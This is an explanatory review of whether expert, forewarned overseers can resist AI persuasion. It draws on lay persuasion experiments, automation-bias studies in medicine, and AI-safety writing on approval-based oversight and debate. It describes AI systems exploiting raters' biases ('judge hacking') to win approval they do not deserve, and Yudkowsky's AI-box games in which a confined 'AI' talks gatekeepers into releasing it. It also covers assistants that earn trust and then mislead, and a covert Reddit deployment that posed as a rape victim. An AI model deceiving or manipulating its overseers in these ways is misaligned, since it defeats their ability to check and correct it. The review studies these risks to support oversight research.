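# Whether forewarned expert overseers resist persuasion measured on lay participants

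## Why does it matter who is being persuaded?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, prefer or decide. In most experiments on it, online workers, students or ordinary voters talked with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Experimenters measured whether the participants' opinions changed, and they often did. These were lay participants, meaning that the experimenters chose them without regard to what they knew about the topic.

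Some proposals from AI safety researchers for keeping capable AI systems under control depend on the judgment of an overseer, a person whose approval or rating decides what an AI system does or what its developers train it to do. An overseer would probably know the field better than a lay participant, would know that the system might try to influence them, and would have colleagues and software to help. If the results from lay participants also hold for overseers, a system that argues well enough could win approval or a high rating it doesn't deserve.

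### Oversight by approval

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), stated the idea plainly in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the Arbital website. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed system would instead take the action it predicted would bring about some outcome in the world.

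The agent, Arthur, predicts how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action, so Hugh does not have to rate them all and can oversee many Arthurs. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they are not. However, Christiano expects failures to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too but does not turn against him.

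Approval can also be used earlier, during training, when people score a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. Either way, the check is a human judgment, and an answer that wins approval on false grounds gets through. Christiano recognises this weakness in his own scheme. Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximised his approval might find exactly those actions. Christiano proposes applying Hugh's approval to Arthur's internal reasoning steps as well, so that no part of the system is searching for Hugh's mistakes.

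Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in Arbital's *User maximization* that anyone who tells a system to maximise a quantity that includes the user's response has told it to optimise the user. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the more recent term "judge hacking" for this problem, in which AI systems learn to exploit the prior beliefs and biases of the people who judge them. The researcher Anna Gausen, in her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes an AI's influence over a person as a weak link in many other risks, including loss of control and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

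### How an overseer differs from a lay participant

The most obvious difference is that a specialist can catch a false premise that a lay participant has to take on trust. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, cite evidence that domain expertise reduces bias, but they also point out that "expert" political forecasters may do worse than non-experts and that expertise often fails to carry over from one domain to another. Experience in weighing evidence doesn't reliably prevent bias either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, lists experiments with short written cases in which professional magistrates, like jurors, showed confirmation bias, framing effects and anchoring (an early number pulls later estimates towards it). Expert knowledge also protects people only on the questions it covers, so someone overseeing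 a system that outperforms every specialist is in the same position as a lay participant on the hardest questions.

Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that someone will try to persuade them. A forewarned overseer can discount what the system says and demand evidence for it, but the warning doesn't show which claims are false. An overseer who can't tell may trust all of them less, including the good ones, or may feel protected and check less.

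Christiano relies most on time and tools. Hugh can, hypothetically, spend far longer on a decision than would be practical if he had to make it himself, and can use powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight, while an online worker has only a few minutes. But hours of conversation also give a persuader more attempts, and an AI assistant may share the blind spots of the system under review. Christiano also worries that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, so he prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

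High stakes can also make an overseer either harder or easier to persuade. A lay participant loses nothing by leaving the session with a wrong opinion, but an overseer who approves sabotaged research may have to answer for it, which is a reason to read slowly. However, a persuader can use high stakes by describing the harm that a refusal would do. Which effect is stronger probably depends largely on whether the overseer's employer punishes wrong approvals more than late ones.

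Repeated contact with the same system may be the hardest difference to reason about from lay experiments, because a single short conversation cannot reproduce it. If overseers later find out whether the answers they accepted were correct, months of contact should teach them where the system goes wrong. Without that feedback, they learn only that the system usually sounds right. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, describes how this could go. An assistant that gives correct answers wherever the user can check them earns trust on questions where the user can't, and the user then lets it filter what they read. The assistant doesn't have to convince the user permanently in one conversation, as long as the user trusts it and comes back before the effect wears off.

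Barnes also offers a reason to be less worried, which is that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short exchanges with parties they don't trust. This applies better to lay participants than to overseers, who have longer exchanges with the system and may come to trust it after some months.

### Can careful people hold out?

Christiano, Irving and Askell think it is possible to find or build good enough judges. Christiano would start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale both up in parallel. An agent could advise its human overseer on how to define a better overseer, or could itself oversee a more powerful successor. For this to work, the early overseers must approve of the scaling-up and be able to recognise real improvements.

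Irving and Askell examine debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win. The hope is that a judge can follow an argument they could never have produced, and that an honest debater can point out the flaw in a dishonest one's case. Irving and Askell expect debate to correct a strong judge's biases but to reward debaters who exploit a weak judge's, so the method may work only above some threshold of judging ability. They call this model an intuition, and they do not know whether people are above the threshold.

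Irving and Askell's optimism rests on an analogy with forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept it up for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy, even one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges", but they warn that domain expertise may be quite different from skill at judging a debate. One of their informal trials shows that other factors matter too. Two specialists debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who believed the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout, which fixed that problem.

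Six years later, Irving still treated the quality of the judge as something to be shown. He co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe to use inside the company. A key assumption is "good human input", meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions they actually judge. Buhl and colleagues confine the system to research questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias, and to a setting that can tolerate some errors. Even so, they did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

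The opposing view is that skilled persuasion could overcome careful people too. Barnes builds forewarning into her definition of "highly competent persuasion". It supposes that people are told they are about to talk to an AI, that it can fabricate realistic video, and that it may lie or try to manipulate them. They can then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the standard if about half of them come away trusting it above their other sources of information, and still do over the next few days.

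She gave a 15% probability that this would be technically possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up". She was writing when GPT-3 was a current model, and was estimating the order in which the two abilities would arrive, not whether such persuasion would ever exist. One reason she doubts it is that past attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the American MKUltra programme, have a poor record. But she also notes that the task suits machine learning well, because developers can pay people to chat and then report their opinions, which is easier than finding out whether an explanation was correct.

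Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict ratings accurately will also learn where raters go wrong, and one that maximises ratings will steer towards those errors. In his view, overseers cannot make up for this by inspection, because a much more capable system will find options whose consequences they cannot foresee.

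In 2002 Yudkowsky also ran an informal experiment in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried, over at least two hours of text chat, to talk a "gatekeeper" into letting it out. The gatekeepers knew what he was trying to do, could decide in advance to refuse, and stood to receive $10 in the first test and $20 in the second if they held firm. Both let him out. He later played three more games for much larger sums, and in *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports that he won the first of these and lost the next two. People still cite the first two tests as evidence. The Spectator, for example, retold the story when discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

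Three wins in five games are weak evidence, since the transcripts are secret and there was no real danger, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results anecdotal. They do count against the idea that a firm resolution made beforehand is always enough, especially as the persuader was only human. But they provide little evidence about an overseer with the help that Christiano's case depends on, such as advice from others and time to think. The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game forbid the gatekeeper to talk to friends or put the decision to a committee, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game simply skips ahead a week.

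Christiano and Yudkowsky have debated this question directly. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines raters of below-average intelligence who each work for a single day, and a much smarter system trained to get high approval scores from them. He expects the system to "hack" the raters, because people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that such a search for approval would leave the original problem unsolved, and said his method works only if developers can make a system more capable without triggering that search. He thought the disagreement came from whether difficult intellectual work can be broken into pieces that modest minds can handle, and hoped that experiments on concrete tasks would settle it. The dispute is therefore more about whether selection, training and assistance can keep an overseer ahead of an ever-stronger persuader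 than about whether an unaided person could resist one.

### Discernment and general suspicion

A safety scheme needs overseers with discernment, which is how much more often a person accepts right answers than wrong ones. An overseer who rejects everything resists persuasion but is useless, because they reject the right answers too. General suspicion makes people accept fewer answers of every kind, and researchers who design an experiment carelessly can easily mistake it for discernment.

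Suppose an overseer sees 100 answers from an AI system, 50 right and 50 wrong. A correct decision is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Overseer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 + 10 = 55 |
| More suspicious | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 35 + 20 = 55 |
| More discerning | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 45 + 30 = 75 |

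If a course on manipulation turned the first overseer into the second, its organisers could truthfully report that wrong approvals had fallen by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. But correct approvals would also have fallen, from 90% to 70%. The gap between the two rates would still be 10 percentage points, so the overseer would be no better at telling right from wrong. Only the third overseer has a wider gap, accepting 90% of what is right and 40% of what is wrong.

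This comparison depends on the even split between right and wrong answers. If the first two overseers kept the same acceptance rates but 90 of the 100 answers were wrong, the suspicious overseer would make 43 correct decisions and the other would make 27. If 90 were right, the suspicious overseer would make 67 and the other 83. An experiment that shows people mostly misleading messages will therefore tend to make suspicion look like skill. Suspicion can still be worthwhile where one wrong approval does far more damage than one wrong refusal, but an overseer can get that protection at any time by approving answers less readily, without having learned anything about the system.

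### Measures of effect

Studies of persuasion report their results in two main ways. One is the change in percentage points, which is the difference between two percentages. If the share of wrong answers that an overseer accepts drops from 80% to 60%, it has dropped by 20 percentage points, or by a quarter in relative terms. Many studies instead ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the average movement in points. An average movement of ten points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people changed their minds completely.

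Researchers use Cohen's d to compare results measured on different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary around the average. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts the average person in the persuaded group above about 58% of the comparison group, and a d of 0.8 puts them above about 79%.

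The effect size d divides the average shift in opinion by the standard deviation, so comparing it between specialists and the public can be misleading. A shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale gives a d of 0.2 in a lay sample with a standard deviation of 25. The same shift gives a d of 0.5 among specialists who mostly agree with one another and have a standard deviation of 10.

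## What did the lay studies measure, and were better-informed people harder to move?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured how far a conversation of about ten minutes moved people's political opinions. A few smaller ones used questions with right answers, which is closer to an overseer's work because the experimenters could count how often participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. All these experiments used lay participants, so the evidence on knowledge comes from comparing better-informed and worse-informed people within those samples. Knowledge made at most a small difference, and researchers detected no effect of self-rated expertise.

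### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved by an average of 9.4 points, and those who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

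The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to argue with facts and evidence shifted participants by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

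Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made no reliable difference. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only about 0.6 points.

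The reward model selected replies for winning agreement without checking whether they were true, so the replies were optimised arguments. The share of accurate claims fell by only 2.2 percentage points. Other changes that made models more persuasive lowered accuracy more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, and the accurate share of its claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. An instruction to argue with facts lowered the accurate share further, from 78% to 62%.

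The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce more and more supporting facts runs short of true ones. Checking claims one by one would be difficult for an overseer, because the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts.

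Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. In the American experiment, with 2,306 people, those who talked with a pro-Trump AI finished 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with a pro-Harris AI. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so each AI moved opinion by only part of it. Forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence cut the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, which fits the British results.

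Opinions moved much further on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without extreme views, opinions ended up 22.7 points apart depending on which side the AI took. Even 99 strong opponents finished 14.8 points more favourable than a control group. Voters had probably heard far more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, but they probably also had stronger loyalties to the candidates, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of knowledge and loyalty.

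### Expert persuaders, lay audiences

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited experts only as persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 6,923 people whose opinions or donations they tried to change were again Prolific participants. In the main experiments, humans and AI models argued for one of ten British policy positions, and the researchers measured the shift in opinion against a control conversation with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

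| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose by about one point, which could have been chance. In a separate experiment, canvassers and an AI asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the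 Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These results show how persuasive the AI was, but not whether a champion debater or a specialist in the policy under discussion would have resisted it, because nobody tried to persuade such people.

Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. An employer could impose the same limits on a system under review. This would help, but the slowed AI still moved opinion about as far as a coached champion did.

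Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The inaccurate share of a persuader's claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers did not test specialists separately, so nobody knows how many of the inaccurate claims specialists would have caught.

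### Questions with right answers

In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 Prolific participants took a quiz that rewarded correct answers. Its ten two-option questions mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some participants worked alone, and the rest chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money by persuading them. For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might be unhelpful.

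Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. With human partners, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, was about 43 percentage points with Claude and 50 with a human. Quiz takers agreed with Claude more often than with human partners in both cases, but the difference was larger when the partner argued for a wrong answer. Part of the discernment reflects what quiz takers already knew, since the figures include questions on which they would have given the partner's answer anyway. Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, but human partners' influence did not.

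Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what makes people discount an AI's advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

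In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed the adviser, GPT-4.5, to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false. Participants did not know about these instructions. They read only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, a much weaker warning than an overseer would have.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer all four times with some participants and for the wrong answer all four times with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned after every conversation whether they had been right, and others never did. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

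| Experiment and participants | Participant's first answer | Feedback | After an always-right record | After an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 undergraduates) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 undergraduates) | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 undergraduates) | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The 48% comes from the experiment that made persuasion hardest. For the last conversation, Jones and colleagues picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. An assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still talked nearly half of them out of their correct answer. A separate group saw a one-line message with the wrong answer instead of having a conversation, and only 16% of those with the same record and no feedback gave way. Each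 group contained only about 40 to 60 people, so the gap between 48% and 38% may well be chance, but the gap between 67% and 21% is much too large for that.

Participants' trust in the assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and trust it more as it proved reliable. Without feedback, repeated contact with a bad adviser barely changed how participants acted. During the first four conversations, they were less willing to accept its false answers than another adviser's true ones, so they must have noticed some errors, but they didn't come to distrust the adviser.

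Feedback taught participants how far to trust the adviser overall, which is a different skill from telling when it is right. In Experiment 1, the adviser argued for the truth in about half of the final conversations and for a falsehood in the rest. It won 76% of the true cases and 82% of the false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Ignoring an adviser can work well if it is always wrong, but an overseer is more likely to have a system that is usually right, and needs to identify the cases where it is wrong.

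The same experiment also bears on Barnes's worry that an assistant could gain trust on questions the user can check and then use that trust on questions the user can't. After four confirmed right answers, the adviser won 96% of the final conversations in which it argued for something false. This record may not have been necessary, since the advisers in Experiment 2 did almost as well with no confirmed record. A good record mainly kept trust from falling.

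Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 263 decision-makers from Prolific who all received feedback. Each participant had a firm opinion, right or wrong, on the final question. GPT-5 won 78% of the conversations about this question when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, while human advisers won 65% and 33%. People with firm opinions therefore showed some discernment, but less against the AI than against human advisers. Liu and colleagues' quiz found the same pattern, although in Experiment 4 the difference could be due to chance.

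An overseer would also want to know whether a system is wrong by mistake, which calls for a correction, or through deliberate deception, which calls for an investigation. Participants in Experiment 1 could not tell, and rated the always-wrong assistant about equally likely to have made errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). They also rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just taken its advice. Asking overseers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will follow it.

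Some of the apparent resistance in these experiments was due to weak persuasion by the AI. When the AI argued for a falsehood and the participant disagreed, it gave up its position in 11% of conversations. All of those conversations were with GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations.

### Did knowledge protect anyone?

Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more accurate on the initial questions, but they were no harder to persuade. In probability they were slightly easier, although one such result among several tests may be due to chance.

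This is weak evidence about real experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced", and most participants were psychology undergraduates. The questions were also so hard that average accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing between two options. The researchers chose each person's discussion questions so that their initial answers were right about half the time, except in the final conversations of Experiment 3, where everyone had started out right. This design removed the main benefit of expertise, which is that experts are right more often to begin with.

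Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, did predict resistance. For each standard deviation higher a participant scored, the adviser succeeded about 3.9 percentage points less often. After Jones and colleagues corrected for the number of traits they had tested, the relationship remained statistically significant for changes in confidence but fell just short of significance for changes of answer. The difference is also small compared with the effect of feedback, which cut the always-wrong assistant's success by 27 percentage points in Experiment 3.

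Confidence is more informative, because it had different effects on people who were right and people who were wrong. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI arguing for a falsehood would persuade 82% of people who held the correct answer with 50% confidence, but 60% of those who held it with 90% confidence. Confidence mattered much less among people who held the wrong answer, where the AI's success in arguing for the truth fell only from 83% to 77%. People who firmly know the answer therefore seem to have some means of resisting that merely stubborn people lack. This is probably the best reason in the lay data to expect specialists to resist persuasion better inside their field. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Specialists' confidence should be more accurate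 on familiar questions, but not necessarily on new ones.

The political experiments point to a small effect of knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 participant characteristics. Only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue clearly mattered. People who already agreed had less room to move. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. These two figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show directly how far the AI moved well-informed people.

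Lin and colleagues used a machine-learning method to look for the kinds of people on whom a treatment works best. It considered 19 characteristics of the Canadian voters and 18 of the Polish ones, including education and political interest. In Canada the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less. These analyses were exploratory and the most important characteristic differed between the two countries, so the details may not hold up elsewhere. Apart from expertise, the Canadian result raises the question of whether overseers who work with AI every day come to trust it more than the average voter does.

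The political scientist Alexander Coppock would predict small differences between groups. He has argued from many survey experiments that persuasive messages tend to move different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. In 2020, he, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported on 59 experiments with political advertisements, which had small effects regardless of who watched them.

Older psychology research gives knowledge and ability a larger role. In a 1992 review of experiments, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that more intelligent people were harder to influence. Wood, Rhodes and Michael Biek argued in 1995 that people who can recall more facts and experiences about an issue are better able to criticise a message about it. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Coppock's. Knowledge could reliably make people a little harder to move while still leaving everyone movable, which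 is roughly the pattern in the AI experiments. But the groups that survey researchers compare differ in party, age or schooling, and few of their members could check a technical claim, so similar movement across these groups is a poor guide to how a cryptographer would respond to a false claim about cryptography.

### Outside the laboratory

Smaller studies also relied on online panels. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. All seven recruited through Prolific or one of two similar services. On average, the models and the humans were equally persuasive, but most of the models, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much weaker than the ones that later beat the debaters.

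The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, which may have made their participants careless. Liu and colleagues did pay, and their quiz takers still gave the wrong answer on nearly half of the questions where Claude argued for it. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their participants chose to take part, and people who would avoid such conversations may react differently. Overseers must have these conversations as part of their job, even if they would rather avoid them.

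There is also a dispute over how far laboratory results on persuasion apply outside the lab. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI beats expert humans at narrow tasks in what Linch calls contrived set-ups, but would expect larger effects in the world by now if AI were that persuasive in general. Linch's best guess is that current systems fall between the median person and the median professional. However, Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, most of which an AI wouldn't need to get a piece of research approved.

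Linch also suggests that experiments might understate what AI can do because ethics rules keep the persuader fairly honest. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's arguments with human ones from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum itself, where its accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. Some of those accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, so the higher score may not come from the lying, but ethics rules would not constrain a system trying to mislead its overseer.

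Much of the gap between laboratory and field probably exists because persuasive chatbots reach fewer people outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend 15 minutes arguing politics with a chatbot unpaid, and platforms can block automated accounts. Overseers read what the system writes as part of their job, so these obstacles protect them much less than they protect voters, and in this respect their situation is closer to the laboratory than to an election campaign.

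When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is also less reassuring for oversight than for politics, because a campaign needs its effect to last until polling day, while an overseer may give approval within minutes of reading the system's case.

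## Do professionals reject wrong AI advice in their own field?

Professionals often follow wrong AI advice in their own field. The most experienced usually do so less, but they still make the error. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice even though their own knowledge or the evidence should lead them to reject it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known diagnosis.

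### Physicians with AI training

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

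The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring plan. For each case, physicians gave three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the other answers earned one or two points depending on how correct they were. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

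Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Much of the score was for sound reasoning, so a physician could follow a wrong recommendation and still earn points. For the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

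Both differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, roughly 28 points on the full score and 37 on the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among those who read the errors.

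The trial had only 22 physicians in each group, short of the planned 25, so the size of the loss is uncertain, although its existence is hardly in doubt. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem. Warning signals beside each recommendation may reduce the problem, since they raised scores by 7.6 points in a similar trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

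Neither group worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of whatever help right advice would have given. Separating the two requires an unaided baseline. Sánchez describes an experiment with this baseline, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar result from a simulated diagnostic task, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

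### How much does experience help?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was an AI system while rating mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

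| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell 23.1 points less among the very experienced radiologists than among the inexperienced ones, a drop about 39% smaller. Among the moderately experienced, the drop was only 6% smaller than among the inexperienced. Even the very experienced radiologists followed a wrong suggestion with a wrong rating more than half the time.

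When the suggestion was right, the three groups were within three points of each other. A hospital that checked only those cases would have seen almost no difference between its newest and most senior staff. The same could happen with overseers of a system that is usually right, because their skill would show only when the system was wrong.

The losses would probably not be the same size in ordinary practice. Sánchez notes that the opening run of correct suggestions served to establish the system's credibility, that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the ratings. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, adds that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the loss may therefore come from not having the help of a correct suggestion.

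Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded what participants thought before they saw the AI's answer. They showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands and asked whether anything was wrong. Participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, and it gave one of its wrong diagnoses with 99.3% confidence.

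When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and by 4.3 points among qualified radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%). When it was right, the radiographers gained 14.7 points and the students 13.0, so the radiographers were not simply ignoring it. The radiographers reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 19% of the time, compared with 33% for students. Changing their minds less often while benefiting as much or more would mean that the radiographers were better at telling right advice from wrong.

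However, the evidence for this is weak. Each person saw three examinations, so the radiographers' result with wrong AI advice is based on only 39 final decisions, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance. Most participants also viewed the images on phones or home computers instead of diagnostic screens.

Both groups lost much less here than the radiologists did in the mammography experiment. One possible reason is that they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Another is that the AI was wrong often enough for people to notice. Average trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups.

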